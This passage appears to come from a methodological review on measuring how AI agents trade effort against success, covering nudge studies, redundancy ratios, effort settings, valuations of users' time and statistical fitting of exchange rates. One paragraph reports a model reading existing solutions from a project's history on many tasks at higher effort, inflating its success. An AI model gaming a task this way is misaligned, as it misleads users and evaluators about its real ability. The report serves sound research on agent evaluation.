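In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh adapted a game psychologists had used to study people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding unknown quantities of different prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth and can spend points to reveal how many of a given prize a basket contains. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), revealing each quantity usually took two points. A player who chose at random earned 150 points on average, and the best possible play earned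 about 184. Revealing all 25 quantities on the largest board took 50 points, more than the average gain of about 34 points from playing perfectly instead of at random.

GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed almost nothing and earned 147 points. GPT-4o Mini revealed many quantities and earned 143, less than random choice would have earned. People earned 161. The two models scored similarly, so their scores alone would not show that they revealed very different amounts of information.

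GPT-4o Mini tended to reveal quantities in multiples of five, which suggests that it was uncovering whole rows or columns. A player that weighed the value of each further reveal would often have stopped partway through a row. GPT-4o Mini's spending may therefore reflect this pattern rather than a strong aversion to picking the wrong basket. Most of the other models' spending was closer to people's, though it still differed measurably.

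In half of one experiment's games, the player could accept a default basket before revealing anything. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

Accepting the default was usually a good move, because it was the basket with the most prizes and taking it avoided the fees. GPT-4o averaged 163 points without the default and 180 with it, while people who had the default averaged 175. Suggestions were less useful. Some games began with the researchers suggesting a randomly chosen basket and revealing its largest quantity. People chose the suggested basket 37% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 99% of the time. All eight models earned less than people in these games. The models followed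 both the default, which helped them, and the suggestions, which probably hurt them, so their willingness to follow a cue isn't good evidence that they had weighed the fees against the odds.

The later version covers fourteen models. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that newer reasoning models behaved more like people but could cost thirty to a hundred times as much to run. Cherep and colleagues call the improvement partial.

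Marking one option as the default could also distort an equal-reward trial. Suppose an agent chooses between A, which succeeds 95% of the time, and B, which takes 8 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. The agent switches to B once A takes 28 steps if the prompt marks A as the default, but once A takes 14 steps if it marks B. The exchange rate is therefore 0.75 percentage points of success per step in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Averaging the two rates would hide this more than threefold difference, which comes only from the label.

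The agent may still have a preference, since it may reasonably treat a default as a sign that someone who knows the task considers that option better. The experimenter can tell the agent that the label was assigned at random, and can also run the same pair without a label. If the switch point still moves with the label, the exchange rate applies only to that way of presenting the choice. A rate measured with defaults may still be the right one for predicting what the agent does on a website that uses them.

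Similar effects occur in more realistic settings. The MIT Media Lab reports more than 80,000 experiments in which 17 models shopped on a website. Product order, prices, ratings and nudges all strongly affected what the models chose. When the user had a preference, such as a tight budget, the models treated it almost as a strict rule. An agent that treated a limit on steps this way would not trade steps for success at a constant rate.

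### Effort beyond what the task needs

Yin and Feng measure waste against the least effort that meets a target chance of success:

redundancy ratio = (actual effort − least sufficient effort) / least sufficient effort

A ratio of 0 means that the agent wasted nothing, and a ratio of 4 means that it spent five times as much as it needed to. An agent might choose the 20-step option A over the 8-step option B. If an 80% chance of success is good enough, B is the least sufficient option and the agent's ratio is 12/8 = 1.5. If the target is 95%, A is the least sufficient option and the ratio is 0. The ratio depends on a target that someone else has chosen, so it can't show whether the extra 12 steps were worth it to the agent.

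The main test used 121 simulated programming edits. One policy read every file in the project before changing anything. Its average redundancy ratio was 22.1 on the simplest edits, 11.0 on those that involved a few files and 5.4 on the hardest. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this pattern is partly mechanical. The policy does about the same amount of work on every edit, so the ratio is highest on the edits that need the least work. They wrote the policy themselves, so its results don't show that real agents behave this way.

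In a smaller test, GPT-4o attempted five edits to a real software library, three times each. Even when told to read everything first, it looked at an average of one to four of the library's ten files. The table shows the number of tokens it used without that instruction, next to the number of tokens in the files it needed to read.

| Edit | Files to change | Tokens in those files | Tokens used | Multiple |
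|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the version number | 1 | 212 | 4,542 | 21 |
| Change the supported version | 1 | 214 | 4,577 | 21 |
| Rename an encoder class | 2 | 2,712 | 34,000 | 13 |
| Rename a decoder class | 2 | 9,975 | 116,406 | 12 |
| Rename the base decoder class | 3 | 10,065 | 259,866 | 26 |

The hardest edit had the largest multiple by this measure. The multiples overstate the waste because an agent resends its instructions and earlier steps to the model at every turn, while the minimum counts each file only once. The test covered only five edits and one model, so it can't establish a general pattern, but it gives little support to the claim that real agents waste most on the simplest tasks.

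Reading more did not reliably make the model succeed either. When told to read everything, the model used about 349,000 tokens on the hardest edit and failed all three times, once because it hit the provider's usage limit. Without that instruction, it succeeded all three times.

The effort settings that Sun and colleagues studied are a different case, because the user chooses the setting before the model starts. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the low setting to $1.24 at the highest, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The extra spending couldn't have improved the outcome on those tasks, but the user couldn't have known that in advance. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the names of the settings only as a ranking of effort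 within one agent, because the same name can mean different things for different providers.

A model can also fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. Of 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five at the highest setting that it had failed at the second-highest, but failed eight that it had solved before. Most of this may be chance. The researchers ran each task once per setting, and in a further test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The evidence that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks is therefore weak.

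The model used some of its extra effort to find existing solutions, which raised its success rate in a way the user might not want. The software tasks originally came with a project history that sometimes contained the solution. GPT-5.6-sol read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at the low setting and 75.0% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An experimenter who gives an agent real work should check that the longer option doesn't just give it more time to find an existing solution.

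Sun and colleagues also let models pick their own effort setting after reading the task. This is closer to the choice in an equal-reward trial, though the model had to estimate the effort required and the odds of success itself. On balance, the models' picks did no better than random ones.

Models did better when they started at the lowest setting and moved to the highest only after an outside check found a failure. For GPT-5.6-sol on terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. All eight models succeeded more often on these tasks, though four of them also cost more. Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, which models fixed at the highest setting did not get. The method needs a reliable check, and equal-reward trials normally rule out retries.

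### Wasted effort and willingness to pay

An agent may take more steps than the task justifies because it overestimates the chance of failure, strongly dislikes failure, or follows the same routine on every task. Only the strong dislike of failure is failure aversion. For each reason, the table shows how three changes would affect an agent that runs too many tests.

| Change | Overestimates the danger | Strongly dislikes failure | Follows a fixed routine |
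|---|---|---|---|
| State the true odds | Fewer tests | No change | No change |
| Raise the price of a test | Fewer tests | Fewer tests | No change |
| Offer a test that can't improve the odds | Skips it | Skips it | Runs it |

The first row holds only if the agent believes the odds it reads. The number of extra steps also has to rise far enough, because an agent that dislikes failure strongly enough would keep taking them if the number rose only a little. A test in which extra steps can't improve the odds avoids this problem. The trial with equal odds and different effort can be that test if the instructions explain that the extra steps check something unrelated to the result.

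Qwen3-8B's behaviour on the factual questions shows why these explanations need separate tests. Without reasoning, it looked up nearly every answer, even when doing so left it only about 10% of the reward. If this reflected a preference, the model would have to be extremely averse to being wrong. Low confidence in its own knowledge seems unlikely to explain the behaviour. The model's stated confidence, before Ding and colleagues corrected it, differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Since the model could answer only about 23% of the questions unaided, most of that gap must have been overconfidence, and an overconfident model has less reason to look things up.

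A fixed routine fits the results better, because the same model looked up far fewer answers once it could reason about how lookups reduced its reward. But the model may instead have been choosing whatever made a correct answer more likely, regardless of the discounted reward, since always looking things up did produce more correct answers. Ding and colleagues did not offer lookups that were known to be useless, which could have separated the two explanations.

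The coding agent always tested first, and GPT-4o Mini made its reveals in multiples of five. These patterns also look more like routines than a dislike of failure. Neither experiment rules out failure aversion, but overspending alone is poor evidence for it.

Spending too little is equally ambiguous, and overconfidence is only one possible explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed almost no information in the basket game, and its choices don't show whether it was avoiding the fees or underestimated the value of the information.

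### Whose cost counts

An agent's steps can use up its own budget, the user's money or the user's time. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of waiting for GPT-5.6-terra by valuing an hour of the user's time at $33.54, the average US wage. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of the model's terminal tasks. Starting at a low setting and moving up after a failure saved 4.8% on the provider's bill compared with always using the highest setting, and 19.5% when the cost of waiting was included.

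An agent that acts for a user has to put its own value on the user's time, and models differ widely in how they do this. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to make decisions for an imaginary user. In one scenario, the user could get some money back by waiting longer for an appointment. The researchers varied the payment and the wait, asked each question five times and fitted a curve to find the payment that each model accepted half the time. For waiting an extra hour, the results were:

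| Model | Payment accepted half the time |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 |

These values could change how an agent trades steps for success even if it has no aversion to work. Suppose finishing a task is worth €5 to the user, and each of option A's 12 extra steps takes 30 seconds. The extra 15 percentage points of success are then worth €0.75, and the user has to wait six minutes longer. At Claude's price, those six minutes cost €1.11, so an agent that used it should choose the quicker option B. At GPT-4o's price they cost €0.53 and at Gemini's only €0.02, so agents that used either should choose A. (This assumes that six minutes cost a tenth as much as an hour.)

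The prices were not very stable. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Mixtral refused even €1,000 when the prompt was in Dutch. Some models also failed a dominance check by turning down money for waiting zero minutes, though asking them to reason first removed or reduced that problem in most cases. Some variation in price is understandable because the models had no information about how much the user minded waiting, but a change of language is little reason to change the price so much.

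The choices were hypothetical and concerned the user's inconvenience instead of the model's own work, so Cedro and colleagues don't show whether a model would save its own steps. Their results give experimenters a reason to specify who is inconvenienced by each step. One version of an equal-reward trial could tell the agent that the user has left and will collect the result tomorrow, so the extra steps use tokens but nobody has to wait. Another could say that the user is watching the screen. If the agent accepts fewer steps in the second version, the difference measures the weight it puts on the user's time.

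## How to compare the trade-off across models

An experimenter can test whether one model works harder than another to avoid failure by giving both the same choices and fitting the same equation to each model's answers. The fitted exchange rate between effort and risk of failure is comparable across models, but the equation's other numbers are not, because they depend on how erratically each model chooses.

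### Fitting one equation to every choice

The experimenter starts with a grid of paired options. Compared with option B, the longer option A might raise the chance of success by 3, 6, 10, 15 or 20 percentage points and take 4, 8, 12, 20 or 40 more steps. The grid combines every gain with every number of extra steps, which makes 25 pairs. If larger gains always came with proportionally more steps, the experimenter could not separate the effect of the gain from the effect of the steps. The experimenter presents each pair in several wordings and in both orders.

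The experimenter then fits a logistic model:

log-odds of choosing A = bp × (gain in success) − bc × (extra steps)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. They are zero for an even split and positive when the agent favours A. The gain is a fraction, so 15 percentage points is 0.15. The coefficient bp measures how strongly the choice responds to success, and bc measures how strongly it responds to steps. Software finds the values of both that make the observed choices most probable. The agent is indifferent when the two terms cancel, so the exchange rate is bc/bp.

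A further term can account for a model's habit of picking whichever option comes first. Suppose a model's log-odds of picking the first option are 3 when A comes first and 1 when B comes first. Half the difference is 1, which is the model's preference for A in log-odds and corresponds to choosing A 73% of the time. Averaging A's share of choices under the two orders (95% and 27%) would instead give 61%, which understates the preference.

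The closest published example is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, in which 12 models chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The log-odds of choosing one portfolio over the other depended on the differences in return and risk, and the ratio of the coefficients on these differences measured risk aversion. Models available only through their developers' interfaces were given 400 pairs of portfolios, 20 times in each order.

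The researchers excluded from the fit any pair in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and used these pairs as dominance checks. All 12 models passed every check, but a model only had to be more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one, so choosing it 51% of the time would have been enough.

### Why raw coefficients mislead

Suppose model X has a bp of 20 and a bc of 0.10, while model Y has a bp of 5 and a bc of 0.05. X's exchange rate is 0.10/20 = 0.005, and Y's is 0.05/5 = 0.010. Y therefore gives up one percentage point of success probability to save a step, twice as much as X, even though Y's step coefficient is half as large.

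The table shows how often each model would choose A when it raises the chance of success by 15 points.

| Extra steps in A | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 61% |
| 12 | 86% | 54% |
| 20 | 73% | 44% |
| 30 | 50% | 32% |
| 40 | 27% | 22% |

Model X has a larger step coefficient than model Y, meaning its choices change more as option A gets longer. But X doesn't switch to option B until A takes 30 extra steps, while Y switches at 15.

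The coefficients are misleading because they shrink as choice noise grows. In the additive model, R is the value of success and k is the penalty for each step. If the agent compares the options with a random error of size s, then bp = R/s and bc = k/s. Doubling the error halves both coefficients but leaves bc/bp at k/R. If X's choices were four times as noisy, its coefficients would be 5 and 0.025. Its exchange rate would still be 0.005, but its step coefficient would fall to half of Y's.

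The portfolio experiment shows how large this effect can be. The coefficient that links a portfolio's value to the model's log-odds was 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.482 for Gemma-4-31B, nearly 40 times as large. As a result, Gemma's raw coefficient on risk was more than ten times Llama's, even though Llama was about twice as risk-averse when measured by the ratio.

Economists who study consumer choices have the same problem. *logitr* (2022), which describes a program for fitting these models, explains that raw coefficients from different data sets aren't directly comparable, while estimates of willingness to pay are. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes an equivalent form of the equation that fixes the coefficient of one attribute and estimates the scale instead. For an equal-reward experiment, this form would be:

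log-odds of choosing A = bp × [(gain in success) − r × (extra steps)]

Here r is the exchange rate, so the software estimates it directly.

The ratio corrects only for noise that weakens both responses equally. If a model often misreads the number of steps but reads the odds correctly, bc shrinks while bp does not, and the model seems more willing to work than it is. The ratio also can't show whether Y gives more weight to steps than X does or less weight to success.

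### Models that always give the same answer

A model with almost no choice noise causes the opposite problem. Suppose that for a 15-point gain, a model always chooses A at 20 extra steps or fewer and always chooses B at 24 or more. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow. With an exchange rate of 0.007, the equation gives an 88% probability of choosing A at 20 extra steps if bp is 200, and more than 99.99% if bp is 1,000. No finite value is best, so the software either stops with a warning or reports very large coefficients and standard errors.

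The experimenter should instead report the interval in which the model switches. Here the exchange rate lies between 15/24 = 0.625 and 15/20 = 0.75 percentage points per step. To find the interval for the whole grid, the experimenter divides the gain in each pair by the extra steps. The lower limit is the largest ratio at which the model chose B, and the upper limit is the smallest ratio at which it chose A.

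Sometimes the lower limit is above the upper one. A model might choose A for a 6-point gain at 12 extra steps (0.5 points per step) but B over a 15-point gain at 20 (0.75). No single exchange rate fits both choices, but a rule of never taking more than 15 extra steps does. If a model chooses A for every pair in the grid and has a single exchange rate, that rate is below 3/40 = 0.075 points per step.

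When a model's weights are public, the experimenter can read its log-odds directly instead of sampling answers. The portfolio experiment did this for seven models. The log-odds stay finite even if the model would almost never give the other answer, so the equation still has a solution. Reading the log-odds directly works only if the model answers immediately, because reasoning first can lead to different answers each time.

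### How certain the exchange rate is

A small experiment might estimate Y's bp as 5 with a standard error of 1, and its bc as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. Each has a relative error of 20%. If the two errors are unrelated, the relative error of the ratio is approximately:

√(0.20² + 0.20²) = 28%

The delta method gives a 95% range of 0.45 to 1.55 points per step. The calculation has to include any correlation between the two estimates, which the software reports.

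The delta method is unreliable when bp could be close to zero, because dividing by a number near zero can give almost any result. Fieller's method is more reliable here. It tests each possible rate r and keeps those for which bc − r × bp is not significantly different from zero. For Y, the range becomes 0.55 to 1.81. If the standard error of bp were 3 instead of 1, the range would have no upper limit. This is correct because the data would then be compatible with a model that ignores the odds, and such a model has no exchange rate.

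Both methods need accurate standard errors. Treating 50 answers to one prompt as 50 independent observations won't give accurate ones, because any phrase in the prompt that makes the model more cautious affects all 50 answers. Repeating the prompt shows how the model responds to that wording and those numbers, but not whether it would respond the same way to different wording or numbers.

The number of independent answers that a set of repeats is worth is approximately:

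m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt that the equation doesn't explain. If ρ is 0.5, 50 repeats give about as much information as two independent answers, and if ρ is 0.1, they give about as much as eight.

The portfolio study treats repeated answers to a pair as independent once the equation has accounted for return and risk. If anything else about a pair affected all 20 answers, the study's standard errors for the models it sampled will be too small. Resampling whole pairs is safer. The experimenter draws pairs at random with replacement, keeps every answer to a pair together, refits the equation and records the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the range.

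There is some evidence that standard errors can be too small even without sampled answers. The portfolio researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have known levels of risk aversion, then estimated those levels from the models' log-odds. For a target of 0.0045, the estimate was 0.00456 with a standard error of 0.000017. For a target of 0.0001, it was 0.000087 with a standard error of 0.000003. The paper says that both targets fall within the 95% ranges, but each is more than three standard errors from its estimate. Training may have narrowly missed the targets, or the standard errors may be too small. Either way, the results show that the method can approximately recover a known trade-off.

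Extra trials are most useful near the point where a model switches from one option to the other. A pair that splits a model's choices evenly is about five times as informative as one where it chooses A 95% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore recommends a broad first round followed by a second round near the estimated switch point. To keep a comparison fair, both models should answer all the second-round pairs, including those chosen for the other model.

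### Steps, tokens and money

The same number of steps can mean different amounts of work for different models. Suppose model X uses 500 tokens per step at $10 per million tokens, and model Y uses 2,000 tokens per step at $2 per million. To complete a typical task, X needs at least 10 steps and Y needs at least 4. The table shows how many percentage points of success each model gives up to save one unit of effort.

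| Unit of effort | Model X | Model Y | Gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.5 | 1.0 | Y |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 | X |
| One US cent | 1.0 | 2.5 | Y |
| The model's own minimum for the task | 5.0 | 4.0 | X |

The choice of unit reverses the ranking three times, although the models' choices are the same in every row.

Tokens are closer to the work a model does, but they are not a common unit of computation. A large model uses more computing power per token than a small one, and models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Money is the natural unit for an operator deciding which model to use. But if a provider halved its prices, the model's exchange rate per unit of money would double without any change in its behaviour.

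Dividing effort by each model's own minimum shows how much success the model gives up to avoid doing twice that minimum. This accounts for differences in efficiency, but the minimum depends on what success rate counts as good enough, which is also a weakness of Yin and Feng's redundancy ratio.

The best main unit of effort is the one the agent sees when it chooses, usually steps. The experimenter can also publish each model's average tokens per step and price per token, so that readers can convert the rate into tokens or money. The conversion is only approximate if later steps use more tokens than earlier ones.

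Models can also have different odds of success on the same task. Suppose the longer option, A, raises X's success rate by 15 points but Y's by only 5, because Y already does well with the shorter one, B. If A takes 12 extra steps, Y gains only 0.42 points per extra step, which is less than its exchange rate of 1, so it should choose B. If Y also gained 15 points, it should choose A. An experimenter who only compared how often each model chose A would mistake this difference in ability for a difference in attitude. To avoid this, the experimenter should either use each model's own measured gain in the equation or use a random draw to set the same odds for both.

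### Scoring reliability and competence

An exchange rate can look precise even if the model chose incoherently or couldn't do the calculation. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reporting three scores for each trade-off. The litmus score describes the trade-off the model makes, the reliability score measures how consistently the model makes it, and the competency score measures whether the model can do a similar task when the prompt specifies a single goal.

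One of their tests measured patience by having the model choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Each model answered every question 20 times, half of them with the options reversed. For each possible interest rate, the researchers worked out the choices of a perfectly consistent agent, which would switch from never waiting to always waiting at one exact sum. The litmus score is the rate whose pattern came closest to the model's choices, and the reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between that pattern and those choices. For the competency score, the prompt stated the user's interest rate, and the researchers counted how often the model chose correctly on offers near the switch point.

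In another test, the model assigned four workers to tasks over 30 rounds and had to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. The litmus score ranges from 0 (all the weight on equality) to 1 (all the weight on revenue). The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation across runs. The table gives results for seven of the 16 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Interest rate | Revenue over equality | Reliability (patience) | Reliability (pay) | Competency (patience) | Competency (pay) |
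|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.5% | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | not tested | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
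| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Claude Opus 4.1's results show why a trade-off needs more than one score. Every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, but the average of 0.19 suggests a moderate leaning towards equality. The model could clearly pursue either goal, so its low reliability came from choosing different extremes in different runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also unreliable, but its low competency score means some of its choices may have been mistakes.

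A pooled score can also hide a trade-off that changes with the size of the stakes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied interest rate was 24.8% for a one-month wait and 9.0% for a five-year wait, so its overall rate of 11.3% is not accurate for either. Its reliability was at least 0.89 at each of the four lengths of wait but only 0.84 overall, because no single rate fits all of them. GPT-5's rates stayed between 4.7% and 5.4%.

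All three scores have equivalents in an equal-reward experiment. The exchange rate corresponds to the litmus score. To measure reliability, the experimenter can compare the model's choices with those of an agent that always switches at the best-fitting rate. To measure competency, the prompt can state how many points each step deducts, for example 0.8, and ask for the option with the higher average return. A model that often chooses wrongly on pairs near the switch point may make similar mistakes when it follows its own preferences.

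An agent that chose at random would have a reliability score of 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between random and perfectly consistent. The score rises if the experimenter adds easy pairs far from the switch point, so both models must be tested on the same grid. A model that ignored the steps and always chose the better odds would score 1, but the switch interval would show that it has no switch point in the grid.

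Fish and colleagues also tested whether the prompt's wording affected their results. They gave six models 36 versions of the patience prompt for a one-year wait. The model explained 97.9% of the variation in litmus scores, and the prompt version had no significant effect. However, the versions differed only in the user's name, so this is weak evidence that the scores would stay similar if the prompt were substantially reworded. Cedro and colleagues found much larger changes when they switched to the first person or to another language.

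The researchers recommend using litmus scores mainly to rank models and say it is an open question whether a figure such as an interest rate carries over to other settings. The same caution applies to exchange rates. An experiment might show that model Y gives up more success than model X does to save a step, without showing that Y would give up exactly one point per step on a real programming task.

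### A protocol for two models

A full comparison could use 160 pairs:

| Type of pair | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Effort against odds | 100 | 80 to fit the equation, 20 to test it |
| Equal steps, odds 60 points apart | 20 | Dominance check |
| Equal odds, 40 steps apart | 20 | Does the model avoid steps? |
| Stated cost per step | 20 | Competency |

The first 100 pairs combine the 25 cells of the grid with four versions of option B, which takes 8 or 16 steps and succeeds 55% or 75% of the time. Each pair appears in three wordings and both orders, and the model answers each of these six forms five times in fresh conversations, giving 30 answers per pair and 4,800 per model. Both models should run at stated temperature and reasoning settings.

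Making the agent do the work after every choice would use a lot of compute. The experimenter can instead tell the agent that each choice has a one in ten chance of taking effect, and then carry out a random tenth of the choices. This reduces the expected work and the expected reward by the same factor, so an agent that follows the additive model should choose as before.

The experimenter should set the exclusion rules before seeing any results:

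- **Unusable answers.** Answers that pick neither option don't enter the fit. If they make up more than 5% of a model's answers, the experimenter reports no exchange rate for it.
- **Failed dominance checks.** The model must choose the better odds at least 90% of the time in each order. The 60-point gap is deliberate. At a gap of 15 points, Y would choose the better odds only 68% of the time, and the rule would exclude it for being noisy.
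- **No aversion to steps.** A model that doesn't favour the shorter option at equal odds stays in the comparison, but the experimenter reports that steps had no measurable cost.
- **Faulty pairs.** If a pair contains an error, the experimenter removes it for both models.

The experimenter then uses the fitted equation to predict choices on the 20 pairs left out of the fit. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, warn against interpreting a fitted function before checking how well it predicts. They fitted many kinds of utility function to six models' choices between gambles and tested the best one for each model on new gambles. It predicted 93.9% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

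The equation can be right and still have low accuracy, because some choices are too noisy to predict. On this grid, even someone who knew the true coefficients could predict only 76% of X's choices and 63% of Y's. A better test is to compare the predicted share of choices for each new pair with the observed share. The equation should also predict better than simple rules such as "always choose the better odds". If it doesn't, the experimenter should publish the shares without an exchange rate.

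The final table might look like this. The coefficients are those of X and Y above, and the other figures are illustrative or calculated from them.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success given up per step, in percentage points (95% range) | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 1.0 (0.7–1.3) |
| bp and bc | 20 and 0.10 | 5 and 0.05 |
| Reliability (random choice = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Competency | 0.98 | 0.95 |
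| Chose better odds at equal steps | 100% | 95% |
| Chose fewer steps at equal odds | 98% | 88% |
| Average error in predicted shares, new pairs | 4 points | 5 points |
| Unusable answers | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Tokens per step | 500 | 2,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |

The ranges assume a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same pair. Treating all the answers as independent would shrink Y's range to about 0.9–1.1 and make it look twice as precise as it is. For a model that never varies its answers, the first row should give the switch interval instead and label it as such, because its width depends on the grid's spacing and not on chance.

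## How training changes the trade-off

An experimenter who designed an agent's reward can work out how the agent should trade effort against risk and check whether its choices match. This is possible with many reinforcement-learning agents, but harder with language models because their training has several stages and combines many incentives.

### Walking further to help

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues measured how far an agent would walk to help another. Their simulated world contained red and yellow fruit. A tall agent could reach all of it and eat either kind. A short agent could eat only yellow fruit and reach only low shrubs, where 30% of its attempts to grasp a fruit succeeded. The tall agent could help by picking and dropping a yellow fruit that the short agent had failed to get.

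A strip of desert separated the yellow fruit from the red. The tall agent could not eat while crossing it, so a wider desert meant going longer without eating in order to help. The researchers trained the agents on deserts 0 cells wide and on odd widths from 1 to 15, then tested them on even widths from 0 to 20. The agents had a memory, which let them adapt to a new desert without further training.

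The tall agent's reward included a penalty for being better off than the short one:

reward = own reward − w × max(own recent reward − short agent's recent reward, 0)

Here w is the weight on inequality. If the tall agent is 4 points ahead, it loses 3 points when w is 0.75 and 1 point when w is 0.25. The researchers trained three tall agents, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with a weight of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5, and the one with 0.25 gave no help.

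This is the order expected from the weights, although with only one agent per weight, some of the difference could be chance. Even if none of it were, the number of crossings would be a poor measure of how much an agent values helping, because w affects both sides of the trade-off. A high w makes the short agent's gain worth more to the tall agent. It also makes the tall agent's own fruit worth less whenever it is ahead, since each fruit it eats widens the gap, so it loses less by missing a meal in the desert.

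Mao and colleagues note that their experiment lacks a control. An agent that keeps helping as the cost rises may care about the outcome, or it may not respond to any cost. To distinguish the two, they would need to show that the same agent does less of a morally neutral behaviour when that becomes costly. They suspect that their agents would behave the same way even if the short agent were absent, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral motives. In an equal-reward experiment, the trial with equal odds serves as this control.

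### Long safe routes and short risky ones

The tall agent received different rewards for helping and not helping. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an equal-reward trial. In its experiment, an agent had to walk past a cliff to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, falling lost 1 point, and either outcome ended the run. The agent sometimes moved in a random direction, so the short route along the edge was riskier than a long detour. The researchers adjusted the chance of a random move and the discount factor until the two routes had similar average returns.

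They then trained one agent with REINFORCE, the standard method, which maximizes average return. They trained the other using second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one policy above another if, for every possible threshold, its average shortfall below that threshold is no larger. The two agents had nearly equal average returns (0.484 and 0.479), but the standard agent fell more often. Both had the same reward function, so knowing what an agent is rewarded for is not always enough to predict its choice. When two routes are nearly tied, the training method can determine which one the agent takes.

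Discounting also makes these rewards less equal than they look. Suppose that options A (20 steps, 95% success) and B (8 steps, 80% success) each earned 1 point for success and lost 1 for failure at the end of the run. With a discount factor of 0.967 per step, both would average about 0.46 points. But a success would be worth 0.51 points with A and 0.76 with B, and a failure would lose the same amounts. A's outcomes vary less, so a risk-averse agent would choose A even if it had no particular dislike of failure. Delivering both rewards at the same time removes this problem.

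In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) produced the same kind of difference by adjusting a single setting. Their agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1 point, and lost 1 point for each step it spent in water. At each step, a strong wind had a 50% chance of pushing it in a random direction. Risk-averse agents took the longest path, far from the water. Risk-seeking agents took the shortest, right beside it, and the risk-neutral agent took one in between.

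The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, as expected. The most risk-averse agent spent the least time in the water but did not always reach the goal. A longer route can replace one kind of failure with another, so experimenters should count both when measuring the odds of success.

### Checking the indifference point

The setting works by changing how the agent learns from surprises. An agent normally keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and moves it a little towards each new outcome. In the modified rule, the size of the move depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected:

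change in estimate = 2a × (outcome − estimate) / [1 + exp(−b × (outcome − estimate))]

The learning rate a sets the general size of the changes to the estimate, and b is the risk setting. When b is −1, an outcome one point below the estimate moves the estimate 2.7 times as far as an outcome one point above it. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the estimate settles at their average plus b times half their variance.

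Delétang and colleagues trained five agents, with settings of b from −1 to 1, to choose repeatedly between a fixed payoff and a variable one. The variable payoff had a variance of 0.5, so an agent that had learned the payoff's average should value it at 0.25 below that average when b is −1 and 0.25 above when b is 1. They tested many combinations of payoffs and recorded each agent's choice in the twentieth round. The region where choices split about evenly shifted in the predicted direction as b rose.

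The match was not exact. The agent with a setting of zero was slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. The two risk-averse agents also made mixed choices over a large region that seemed to depend only on the variable payoff. The researchers have no clear explanation for this, but suggest that these agents act as if an opponent controlled the payoffs, in which case it can be sensible to choose unpredictably. An experimenter who treated every even split as an indifference point would misread these two agents.

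### Risk aversion learned from bad luck

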